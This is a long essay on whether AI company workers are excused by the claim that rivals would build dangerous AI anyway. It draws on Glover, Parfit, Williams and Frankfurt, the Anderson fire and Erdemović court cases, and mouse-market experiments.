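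Pay also separates the AI researcher from the cashier. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, Geoffrey Miller argues that people at AI companies ignore their qualms because they are paid hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year. Someone who earns that much can usually afford to leave and can't easily claim to have had no choice, though high pay doesn't show bad faith.

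A tobacco worker can make a lesser-evil argument too. Suppose a chemist joins a cigarette company to develop a brand half as deadly. If smokers switch to it, she saves lives that another chemist might not have saved. But if the safer brand persuades twice as many people to smoke, she has saved no lives overall. People who join an AI company to make its models safer face the same problem if safer models attract more customers and investment to the race.

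### A gunman who would kill fewer people

Now suppose that the next man on the stairs has a machine gun and would kill forty people. The first gunman says that he shot twenty to clear the stadium before the other man arrived. This is the first change to the story that makes the rival relevant to the verdict, because the gunman now claims that his act saved twenty lives rather than that it made no difference.

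A critic in Samin's thread used a similar case, in which an assassin is about to kill two people but offers to spare one if you kill the other. The critic said that anyone who accepts should be prosecuted for murder, even though accepting saves a life. This mostly matches common morality, in which reducing the number of deaths does not always justify killing someone.

Someone else in the thread suggested that an Anthropic employee might defend the company by estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic builds AI that matches human abilities, but a 30% chance if another company does. Helping Anthropic succeed might then be more promising than seeking an international pause. One reply was that the comparison works only if Anthropic builds such AI first and the other companies then don't build it.

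If other companies build dangerous AI too, Anthropic, like any careful company that joins the race, adds its own danger to theirs. Similarly, the gunman who kills twenty people saves nobody if the man with the machine gun comes up the stairs anyway.

Other critics deny that any company would be much safer than the rest. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that no team could build superintelligence with anything like modern methods without causing a catastrophe. If so, the lesser-evil argument fails because every builder is about equally deadly. The company is then like the gunman in the original stadium case, whose victims would otherwise have been killed by the next gunman.

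#### The camp guard

Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch included the polluting fish farmers, considers a harder case in Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). Someone had run a Twitter poll on whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Alexander grants that taking the job would have good consequences, but asks whether a deontological bar still forbids it. A deontological bar is a rule against an act that applies even when breaking the rule seems likely to have better results.

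He compares this with supporting the less dangerous of two AI companies, one with a 90% chance of causing a disaster and the other with 80%. The safer company is about 89% as dangerous as its rival, so it is almost exactly as much of an improvement as the guard.

Alexander tentatively proposes a rule that lets people join a harmful practice if holding back would only let their opponents win. He concludes that working with the most responsible AI companies doesn't currently break this rule. But he notices that it would also let someone take the guard's job. He thinks that forbidding this would require people to act as if everyone would follow their rule, even when they know others won't, and Ukraine would then have to disband its army. He leaves the problem unsolved. Anyone who is sure that the guard should refuse therefore has reason to doubt the rule, and can't rely on it to defend the AI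 companies.

It also matters how brutal the guard is compared with the others. A guard who isn't brutal at all and smuggles prisoners out at night is a hero, and MacAskill's example of Schindler is close to this. A guard who is 90% as brutal still has to beat people himself. In the 15%-against-30% example, Anthropic would be half as dangerous as its rivals, which is much better than the guard's 90%. But a company can only estimate how dangerous its future AI will be, whereas a guard knows how hard he hits people.

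The guard also fills an existing post, whereas Anthropic's founders created another company. A critic in the LessWrong debate offered a closer comparison. If two political factions are drawn to genocide, the critic argued, that doesn't make it right to found a third that also wants genocide but has wiser leaders. A defender of plans like Anthropic's replied that he would be completely comfortable with someone founding such a party, because it could make genocide less likely. That might be true if the party won over the other factions' supporters and restrained them, but it could also make genocide more respectable.

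In the discussion under Miller's post, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust called comparisons between AI workers and Nazis abhorrent. Another participant, who was also Jewish, replied that it would be irresponsible to refuse to learn anything from that history. The camp guard case is a comparison of two arguments, not of AI workers and Nazis, but the horror of the setting can still influence people's answers.

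In a milder case with the same structure, a loan shark needs someone to threaten people who fall behind on their payments, and an applicant plans to be 10% less frightening than his colleagues. Many people would still tell him not to take the job, but probably with less certainty than they would tell the guard. So some of the force of Alexander's example comes from the camp, and not just from the weakness of the lesser-evil argument.

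### Whether refraining has to save someone

The defender in the LessWrong debate objected to comparisons with murder. He thought that a person lives if you don't murder them, but that if you don't race to build AI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. He therefore wanted to compare the consequences of taking part with those of staying out.

His critic answered that this isn't a difference, because murder victims can have more than one enemy. If several people are planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong for you to murder him, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed than theirs. The stadium case supports the critic, since the gunman's victims would have died whatever he did. The defender is right about ordinary murders, but killing can be wrong even when refraining wouldn't save the victim.

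The defender then switched to the example of a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient even though it might kill the patient. AI companies don't intend to kill anyone, he said, so they are more like the surgeon than like Bob's murderers. The critic replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that operating on a dying stranger without asking is wrong even if the operation is worth the risk.

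Consent is a serious problem for the companies, because nobody has asked the eight billion people they put at risk. Lack of consent isn't always decisive, since a surgeon may operate in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and there is no time to wait. An AI company could claim a similar emergency, but the public can answer, and the companies have had years to ask.

The defender pointed out that common morality already makes exceptions for consent, for self-defence and for innocent people forced to do terrible things. He proposed another exception for cases where a disaster may well happen anyway. People who believe they can make it less likely, even after allowing for their own biases, may act in ways that add some risk of their own. For example, he wanted countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but not alone.

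The critic was less sure about nuclear weapons but thought that a country that believed such weapons threatened human survival should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm. The critic also distrusted the proposed exception, because people who break moral rules for complicated reasons are often wrong about the consequences. Leaders of AI companies are particularly prone to this error, because they would be judging their own biases while standing to make a fortune.

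The critic said that building dangerous AI might be acceptable, or at least only morally murky, for a company that loudly said "Stop all of us, including me." Another participant compared that plea to asking for consent, because it gives the public a chance to refuse. The defender thought the standard was reasonable and was happy to hold Anthropic to it, though he doubted that governments always express what their people want.

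He also conceded that he would consider it highly reckless for a company to push ahead if it were the only one able to cause human extinction and could remove the risk by stopping. His defence of Anthropic therefore depends entirely on other companies being able to cause extinction too. Suppose only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could build such AI, and each stayed in the race because it thought it was safer than the other two. All three could cite his exception, even though at least two would be wrong about being the safest.

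## Whether harm that would have happened anyway is still yours

Hardly anyone would acquit the gunman in the stadium, although two other men were about to kill the same twenty people. It is harder to explain what he did wrong, because staying at home would have saved nobody. Anyone who judges acts by the difference they make seems to have no grounds to blame him. Philosophers have argued about this problem for half a century, often using a weapons scientist as their example. Judges have had to rule on versions of it in cases about a forest fire and a massacre.

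### Making no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he offers the replacement excuse, saying truthfully that somebody else will do it if he doesn't.

In the paper's best-known example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), a hundred hungry bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms about doing it again. Then they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody can tell the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. The villagers go as hungry as before, but every bandit can claim that he did no villager any noticeable harm.

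Glover counts each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), course notes on the paper, applies this to the raid. Together the bandits eat 10,000 beans, so each is responsible for 100, which is one villager's lunch. The second raid is therefore as bad as the first.

Counting fractions of a harm works in the bandits' case, because each villager would have kept one more bean if one bandit had stayed at home. It doesn't work in the scientist's case, because his country gets the same weapons even if he stays at home.

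Dividing responsibility into shares can also give the wrong answer about what to do. Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Five people are free to help, and any four of them, standing on a platform, are heavy enough to raise the lift. One of the five could instead go elsewhere and, without help, save ten other people. If all five save the miners together, each one's share is twenty lives, so a rescuer who counts shares will stay with the miners. The ten other people then die, even though four rescuers would have been enough to save the miners.

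In a second version, only four people can help, and the lift needs all of them. One of them could leave and save fifty other people instead. Splitting the credit equally would give him only twenty-five of the miners, which would favor leaving, even though all hundred miners would then die. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves all hundred miners, with the help of the others. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a joint pause needs every leading AI company and one of five refuses, that company can't say it is responsible for only a fifth of the failure.

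Parfit therefore holds that an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the agent acted differently. Glover's scientist harms nobody by this test, and neither does an AI company that an equally dangerous rival would immediately replace, provided that nobody else reacts. A strict consequentialist, who judges each act only by its results, has to accept the replacement excuse in that case.

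But a consequentialist should not accept it just because the difference looks tiny. Parfit argues that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but that a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would be making a serious mistake. If a company had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of all eight billion people by stopping, then stopping would save 8,000 lives in expectation. An equal chance that stopping would cause such a disaster would cancel this out, so the company has to compare the two chances rather than dismiss both.

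Even a consequentialist who accepts the excuse may have reason to blame the company, because blame has consequences of its own. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, notes that the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart dismissed "the responsibility" as "a piece of metaphysical nonsense". Someone who agrees with Smart will ask only whether blame would improve what people do next, not whose the harm really is. A town can sensibly fine a driver who runs a red light on an empty road, because the fines make other drivers more careful when the roads are busy. Similarly, a gunman who kills someone a second gunman would otherwise have killed is still dangerous next week, because he is willing to shoot and there may be no second gunman then.

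### What people do together

Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. By Parfit's comparison, neither shooter harms him, because he would have died even if that shooter had not fired. But Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He adds that an act may be wrong, even if it harms no one by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On this principle, the shooters act wrongly because together they kill the man.

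The principle also applies to harms more serious than stealing beans. The New Statesman describes another of Parfit's cases, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up a thousand pain machines by one notch. A thousand victims end up in severe pain, although no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Kagan (2011) explains that such cases trouble consequentialists in particular because the results are bad if enough people act, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do.

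To decide who belongs to the group, Parfit looks for the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The murdered man would have lived if the two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but the killers acting differently would have been enough, so Astaire is not in the group.

When AI companies pose separate dangers, each is at fault even without this principle, because each one raises the total risk. The principle matters when all five companies in the earlier example share the same fatal flaw, so that one company leaving would not reduce the risk. Together they still put everyone in danger, and none of them can escape blame by pointing to the other four. Whether a company belongs to this group depends on whether its own AI has the flaw, not on whether its rivals would carry on without it.

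One difficulty, which Parfit admits, is that there may be no single smallest group. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough, any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so ten different pairs qualify. A critic might also ask why other people's actions should matter. If the fifth rescuer is free to leave because the miners don't need him, the second killer might say that his bullet was just as unnecessary. One answer is that the rescuer leaves to save ten people, while the killer has no such reason to shoot. Parfit also claims only that such an act *may* be wrong, which leaves room for a company with a good enough reason to take part.

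The principle also doesn't quite fit the stadium case. Both of Parfit's killers fired, but the men on the stairs ran away, so the gunman's shots were not part of any set of killings. He is guilty under this principle only if we count what the other two men were ready to do. AI companies are closer to Parfit's killers, because their rivals are already building AI.

Parfit also says that people can choose the best act open to them individually and still not have done all they should. He thinks they should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and persuade the group to do so if they can. Even if a company is right to race while its rivals do, it may therefore be wrong not to try to get everyone to stop.

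#### Two fires

American courts faced the problem of the two killers long before Parfit wrote about it. Someone who sues for damage normally has to show that it would not have happened but for what the defendant did. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. It works much like Parfit's comparison and fails in the same case, when two causes are each enough to do the damage.

The standard example comes from Minnesota in 1918. According to CasebriefsCo's *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co*, Jacob Anderson claimed that a locomotive had started a fire in a bog near his land that August. The fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. Soon afterwards, one of the great fires sweeping the north-east of the state reached the same land. The railway blamed the other fires, which were of unknown origin. H2O's casebook entry *Jacob Anderson v. Minneapolis, St.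 Paul & Sault Ste. Maire Railway Company* adds that it was unclear at trial which fire or combination of fires had done the damage.

Under the "but for" test, the railway could have argued that Anderson would have lost everything anyway. But in 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court approved an instruction that let the jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage (Casebriefs, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S. P. & S. S. M. R. Co*). LexPlug's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* summarises the rule as applying even if the other fire would have been enough to cause the damage by itself. A dissenting judge in the same court's *McCool v. Davis* (1924), another fire case, likewise asked whether the defendant's fires had "helped to consume or destroy" the property, rather than whether it would have survived without them.

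The railway had a better argument than a company that says someone else would have done the same harm, because the other fire was already burning. An arsonist who says that his neighbour *would have* lit the same fire is pointing to a fire that never existed. But the Minnesota rule is about who pays for a loss, and a court can make somebody pay without finding them wicked. The railway might also have objected that land a few hours from burning isn't worth much, but that would only justify paying less. By the same reasoning, a company that brought a catastrophe forward by one year would take a year of life from each of eight billion people.

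### What somebody else would do

Williams thought it was a mistake to look only at outcomes, whether of one act or of many together. In one of his examples in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family and is bad for their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there, and the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the research along faster.

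The older chemist uses two versions of the excuse. He first says that the laboratory will carry on regardless, which is the replacement excuse, and then that George would do less harm than the keener chemist, which is the lesser-evil argument. His case depends mostly on the second, which assumes that George, like Schindler, will be less zealous than his employers would like.

Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should take the job, because utilitarians assume what he calls negative responsibility: people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for whatever the keener chemist does. Williams objects that this leaves out the common idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and not in the same way for what others do. He connects this idea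 with integrity, since George's opposition to such weapons is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of somebody else's plans.

Williams's other example makes the objection harder to accept. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers, as a privilege to a guest, to free the rest if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams accepts that shooting the villager may be right, but denies that it is obviously right. Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot, because Pedro has his own intentions. If Jim refused and the captain said this left him no alternative, Williams writes, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase."

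The obvious criticism of people like George is that they are squeamish, keeping their own hands clean while someone else makes worse weapons. Williams replies that finding an act repugnant is more than an unpleasant feeling because it expresses a belief that the act is wrong, and calling the feeling self-indulgent doesn't show that the belief is false. That is a fair answer to the charge of squeamishness, but it doesn't show that George should refuse. In Jim's case, refusing would preserve his integrity but lead to nineteen more deaths, and those nineteen people would have good reason to think his integrity wasn't worth their lives.

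If a careful AI company could save humanity by taking part, it would be more like Jim than like George. But Jim knows that nineteen people will live if he shoots, because the captain has said so and Williams asks readers to believe him. A company has only its own estimate of whether taking part will save anyone. The villagers are also begging Jim to accept, so he has consent that AI companies lack.

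Williams himself warned that such examples can mislead. They limit the choices, which he thought might be a particular problem in George's case, and they ignore how the person got into the situation, which might be a problem in Jim's. Both warnings apply to AI companies. The companies can campaign for a pause as well as choose whether to build, and some of their founders helped start the race they now describe as a dilemma.

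#### The man who could not have done otherwise

Another defense of the company is that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, philosophers on both sides of the free will debate usually took this for granted until about fifty years ago. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argued that it is false.

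He begins with a man called Jones, who has decided to do something for his own reasons. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts only from fear, he is not to blame for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision, and the threat plays no part even though it would have moved him, he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

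A critic can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat, so he did have an alternative. Frankfurt therefore introduces Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and is very good at predicting his decisions. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would use a potion, hypnosis or direct tampering with his brain to make him do it. But Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones is fully responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

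Frankfurt notes that Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black. He infers that a circumstance excuses people only if it helps to explain why they acted. His replacement principle is that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

The main dispute about this example is over how Black can know in time what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides a certain way. If the twitch guarantees the decision, a critic can say that Jones was never free, and if it doesn't, Jones might still have decided differently. David Widerker and Robert Kane are among those who think such examples are fundamentally flawed, and *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new one meant to avoid their objections. Another critic, Carl Ginet, says that Jones's responsibility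 depends partly on whether he could have prevented the sign that Black watches for. Loutensock replies in *Ginet’s Argument against Frankfurt Cases* that this assumes the principle in dispute.

AI companies can stop building, so their conduct can be judged without settling this philosophical dispute. Their rivals supposedly make only the result unavoidable. Someone could therefore accept Frankfurt's argument and still say that a company is to blame for taking a reckless risk but not for the deaths that follow. That position concedes less than the critics want, but it still assigns the company some blame.

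Frankfurt's test for excuses is still useful. If a company would go on building for the money or the glory even without rivals, then its rivals excuse it no more than Black excuses Jones. A company that would stop has a better claim that competition explains what it does. Many companies probably have mixed motives, as Krueger's list suggests. Frankfurt says that a man who acts partly because he has no alternative, but also because it is what he really wants to do, may well be responsible.

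### A rule for when others break it

People often answer "it makes no difference" with "what if everyone did it?" According to the Pomona College notes, this question is meant to shift attention from the effects of one person's act to the effects of everyone's. But Parfit points out that someone who knows their contribution would make no difference can be happy for everyone else in that position to withhold theirs too. An engineer who is certain of being replaced by someone just as bad could likewise be happy for every such engineer to take the job.

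Scott Alexander looked for a better rule in the Astral Codex Ten essay that discusses the camp guard, where he asks what makes something a deontological bar. He started with the ban on assassinating elected leaders, even very bad ones. One reason for the ban is that a would-be assassin is probably wrong about what would follow. But the ban should hold even for a brilliant forecaster who is right, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, and society is stable only if all of them refrain.

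Alexander first considered the old advice to act as if everyone would follow your example. That rules out assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better off if every country did. He then considered a rule against being the first to break a norm that most people keep. This lets Ukraine have an army, because other countries have them. But it is hard to say when a norm has stopped working. Alexander doesn't think the attempts to kill President Trump permit anyone to retaliate in kind.

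The second rule also permits too much. Alexander asked whether he could exaggerate the merits of an excellent charity on his blog to raise more money for it. Mild misinformation is so common online that there is clearly no working norm against it, but he still thinks he shouldn't spread any. So he proposed a third rule: don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that your enemy would take advantage of you for keeping it. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because Russia would keep its own, but Alexander must stay honest because other bloggers' falsehoods are not directed at him and don't doom him to lose.

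Alexander might lose a tenth of his subscribers to dishonest bloggers, or his political causes might lose a tenth of their votes. He thought a loss this large would not justify lying, but he could not say how large a loss would, or whether he really believed that any loss would.

On AI, he judged that the norm against supporting AI companies had thoroughly broken down, because they already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars. He admitted that this reasoning would also permit the guard's job.

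Alexander's third rule may be stricter than he noticed, because it can be read as forbidding the guard's job. The guard is more like the blogger than like Ukraine, since the other guards are not attacking him and he doesn't lose to them by turning the job down. Prisoners would suffer a little more if the guard refused, but the people the charity helps would also suffer if the blogger stayed honest, and Alexander didn't count that as a reason to lie.

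The bar would then forbid much work on AI too. A company that stops and loses customers to a rival is in much the same position as a blogger who loses subscribers. It resembles Ukraine only if the rival's victory would be a disaster that the company could prevent by taking part. To argue that, the company has to return to the lesser-evil argument and make the estimates that the bar was supposed to make unnecessary.

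#### Whether the bar depends on what people believe

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, objects that no bar could forbid supporting AI companies in general, since nobody would object to a company that used AI to help puppies. The bar must concern companies that are likely to do great harm, and the reply argues that it binds only people who believe this about the company they support. Similarly, a guest breaks the rules of the house by smashing a glass deliberately, but not by dropping one. Without the condition about belief, according to the reply, such bars are "simply consequentialism in disguise", because they depend entirely on how likely the harm really is.

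Commenters disagreed. One argued that rules exist to coordinate people with different beliefs, including those who think the rule is wrong in their case. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" is strong because it has no exceptions. The author answered that everyone who drives takes some risk of killing somebody, and nobody thinks this breaks the commandment. People really mean murder, and the idea of murder already includes intention.

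If the author is right, the bar applies most strictly to the people most worried about the danger. It might forbid Hubinger to work on a more powerful model but let someone who has never thought about the danger do the same work. This is an uncomfortable result because it gives people a reason not to look into the danger. One remedy is to judge people by what they should believe given their evidence, as the law often does with carelessness. The author's practical advice holds either way: critics who think a developer is wrong about the danger should say so, rather than accuse the developer of breaking a rule that depends on beliefs the developer doesn't hold.

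### The soldier who could have saved nobody

In one of Parfit's cases, a poisoner has tricked a man into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it, because the dying man loses nothing and the poisoner is the real murderer. The bystander is not part of the group that harmed the man, because the poisoner alone could have spared him.

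In 1997 an international court had to decide whether a soldier could use a similar defence. Dražen Erdemović belonged to a Bosnian Serb army unit that took part in the massacres after the attack on Srebrenica (the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* describes the background). On 16 July 1995, at a farm near Pilica, he shot about seventy unarmed Muslim civilians. He confessed and pleaded guilty, and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to ten years in prison. But he said he had acted under threat of death, and that the prisoners would have died whatever he did.

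The appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. The tribunal's press summary, ICTY's *Erdemović Case* (1997), sets out the reasoning of two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah. They found no settled international rule. Civil-law countries generally accept duress as a complete defence to murder, while common-law countries such as England reject it. So they asked what rule would best serve the law's purpose, which they took to be guiding soldiers and protecting the weak in wartime.

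They feared that a complete defence would let criminals protect their agents from punishment by threatening them. They also thought that a soldier, whose job carries the risk of death, should resist threats better than a civilian. Duress could still reduce the sentence, in some cases to nothing, because a person who acts under it is less to blame.

Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, disagreed. He found four conditions for duress in earlier cases. The accused must face an immediate threat of severe harm to life or limb and have no adequate way to escape it. The crime must not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have got into the situation voluntarily. Killing an innocent person to save oneself will usually fail the test of proportion, because no judge can decide that one life matters more than another. But if the victims will die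 anyway, Cassese argued, refusing only adds the soldier's death to theirs.

He thought that courts after the Second World War had recognised this difference. In 1946 a Canadian military court rejected the defence of duress in principle for men who had killed a wounded airman, in a case where nobody had argued that the airman would have died anyway. The same year a British court was willing to consider the defence for Gustav Jepsen, a guard who shot six prisoners during a mass killing that would have gone ahead without him. The court convicted Jepsen, but had some doubt about whether he had acted under compulsion and sentenced him to life imprisonment instead of death.

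Cassese also imagined a van driver who doesn't know that his passengers are prisoners on their way to execution. When they arrive, the killers order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed, so that he will share their guilt and keep quiet. Cassese argued that the law should not demand "acts of martyrdom". A light sentence would not answer his objection, because a conviction still means that the driver should have behaved differently.

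Cassese combines a justification with an excuse. He suggests that shooting was the lesser evil because refusing would have meant more deaths, and that even a wrong choice would be forgivable because society can't expect martyrdom. The majority could accept part of the excuse, since they agreed that duress makes a person less blameworthy.

Neither side's reasoning helps an AI company much. The majority worried about impunity, and a similar worry applies to the AI race. If having a reckless rival were a complete defence, every reckless company would give all the others a defence. Cassese's opinion is more favourable to the accused, but he didn't think it was enough that the victims would have died anyway. The soldier also had to be facing death or serious injury, and no company faces that for stopping.

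The companies would also struggle to meet his fourth condition. Cassese wanted a new trial to establish whether Erdemović had joined his unit knowing that it meant to commit crimes, or had stayed after finding out. If so, he could not plead duress. Cassese also thought that judges should consider whether a soldier had reported the crime as soon as he could, and what rank he held, since the lowest ranks usually have the least choice. Both considerations again favour junior staff over founders.

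Erdemović never had the trial Cassese wanted. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and the tribunal cut his sentence to five years.

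## Whether blaming the companies does any good

How much blame someone deserves is a separate question from what blaming them achieves. Scolding one of Alexander's fish farmers would not clean the lake, even if he deserved it. But a goalkeeper may train harder after fans blame him for a shot that nobody could have saved. The judges who refused Erdemović a complete defence were thinking partly of how other soldiers and their commanders would behave if courts allowed one.

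So even if AI companies deserve blame, the wrong-target argument may be right that blaming them is wasted effort. That depends partly on how people at these companies use the competition excuse. If they build AI for other reasons and mention rivals only when someone objects, rejecting the excuse won't change what they do. If the excuse helps them decide to build it, public refusal to accept the excuse might change what they do. Economists have run experiments on whether people act on this excuse.

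### Mice, money and groups of eight

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. When participants decided alone, 45.9% were willing to do it for €10. When buyers and sellers bargained in a market where every deal killed a mouse, 75.9% were willing. The result became famous as evidence that markets erode morals.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the experiment and found the same main effect, but disputed the explanation. The original compared a single decision made alone with repeated decisions in a market. When people made repeated decisions in both settings, the difference disappeared. The best-known experiment in this field is therefore weak evidence that competition changes how people behave.

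A later experiment gets closer to the replacement excuse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, and showed them a video of mice dying in gas. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and condemn one mouse, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. (The mice were left over from research, and the laboratory would otherwise have gassed every one of them, as participants learned afterwards.)

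When people were alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% in groups. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if groups had no effect. Every group had at least one person who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died.

The group members behaved roughly as the replacement excuse would predict. Suppose a woman would give up €40 to save eight mice. Deciding alone, she would turn down the €10. In a group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If she puts the chance of that at 20%, refusing is worth only €8 to her, so she takes the money. Participants took the money less often when they thought the other seven were more likely to refuse. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% would have taken it if they had decided alone about eight mice. They also estimate that about 14% of people refuse on principle, whatever they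 expect the others to do.

Most of those who took the money were right that the mice would have died anyway. If each person has a 41.4% chance of refusing, as in this experiment, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2%. Half the group members thought it was above 10%. Falk and colleagues conclude that more of them would have killed the mice if they had known the true odds. Correcting people's beliefs about their rivals can therefore make the excuse more tempting, which is a problem for critics who hope to defeat it with facts alone.

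The researchers found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. People who made the choice a second time became more selfish in groups but not, on average, when they decided alone. In another version, group members chose one after another, and almost nobody gave to the charity after learning that somebody had already taken the money. The situation of AI companies is closer to this version, because each can see that the others are already building.

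#### When a norm gets in the way

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested the excuse in experiments where a competitor might take a profitable deal that someone else had turned down for ethical reasons. An earlier version of the paper (2017) reported that when no social norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else would do it anyway. They did not use this excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act.

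The published version is more cautious, describing the data only as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse. Later work is mixed too. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, cite a 2024 market experiment in which the excuse completely eroded moral behaviour, even though the participants agreed with a norm against using it. Getting people to say that an excuse is bad may not stop them from acting on it.

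Danzer and Holzmann ran their own survey experiment with 2,369 Germans. In one question, participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that took equally long, cost €25 more and emitted 156 kg less carbon dioxide. The trip was imaginary, but for a fifth of the participants, the researchers turned one answer into cash for the participant or a donation to cut emissions. Some people read that the flight would leave anyway and that somebody else might take the seat if they didn't. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read no such statement. This kind of statement had a similar but statistically weaker effect on the choice of a cheap T-shirt, and no clear effect on the choice of apples from New Zealand.

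Other participants read that the seat might stay *empty* if they didn't fly, which made them 12.1 points more likely to choose the plane. The two statements imply opposite things about what other travellers will do, yet both encouraged flying. People seem to have been accepting whatever excuse they were given more than reasoning carefully about who would replace them. Reading that somebody else might take the seat also made people think that flying was more common. These results come from a preliminary draft, and the effects are modest.

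#### From the laboratory to the boardroom

An AI company stands to gain far more from going ahead than a student with €10 at stake, but the harm it fears is also far worse than the death of some mice. Its staff have years to think and can discuss the decision with one another. These differences could make researchers more or less likely to stop, so the size of the effect in Bonn doesn't indicate how many AI researchers would stop if the replacement excuse were unavailable.

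The mouse experiment did not test blame either. Falk and colleagues handed out the payments in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what anyone else had earned, whereas people who join an AI company usually do so publicly, and their friends can say what they think of it. Research on norms is more relevant and gives some reason to hope that clear disapproval would weaken the excuse, though the evidence is divided.

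The excuse also seems to matter inside AI companies. Coxon told Time magazine that his colleagues worked in an "atmosphere of almost resignation". He said they had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of the safety researchers he knows fear that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and that they may take part in an enormous harm if they carry on. Neither man measured how common these feelings were, and both had just left the company they were describing.

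Someone can also believe they were replaceable and still reject the excuse. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, said Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused. But he added, in a remark that Falk and colleagues quote, "that doesn't excuse it." He compared the excuse to saying that murder is acceptable if someone else would have done it.

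### Whether to call people evil

A clear norm might weaken the excuse, but somebody would have to create it. Scott Alexander thought the norm against supporting AI companies had already broken down. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants to create a norm by publicly shaming the people who lead, fund, defend or work for these companies.

Miller argues that people morally judge other people, not abstract forces such as Alexander's Moloch. Parents who believe somebody is endangering their children denounce that person and ask others to help. He thinks critics who say AI may kill every child alive but stay friendly with its builders look as if they don't believe it. He wants people to ostracise AI workers until they feel ashamed, then offer them a way back if they blow the whistle on their employers and join the campaign against the companies.

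One commenter on his post agreed that the conflict was moral as well as technical but objected to calling people evil. The commenter cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans in his neighbourhood, and his wife Berurya tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. By that standard, it is fair to tell an AI researcher "The work you're doing is evil" but not "You are evil", because the second makes it harder for the researcher to change their mind gradually. Another commenter warned that a quick apology can't undo wrongly branding someone as evil.

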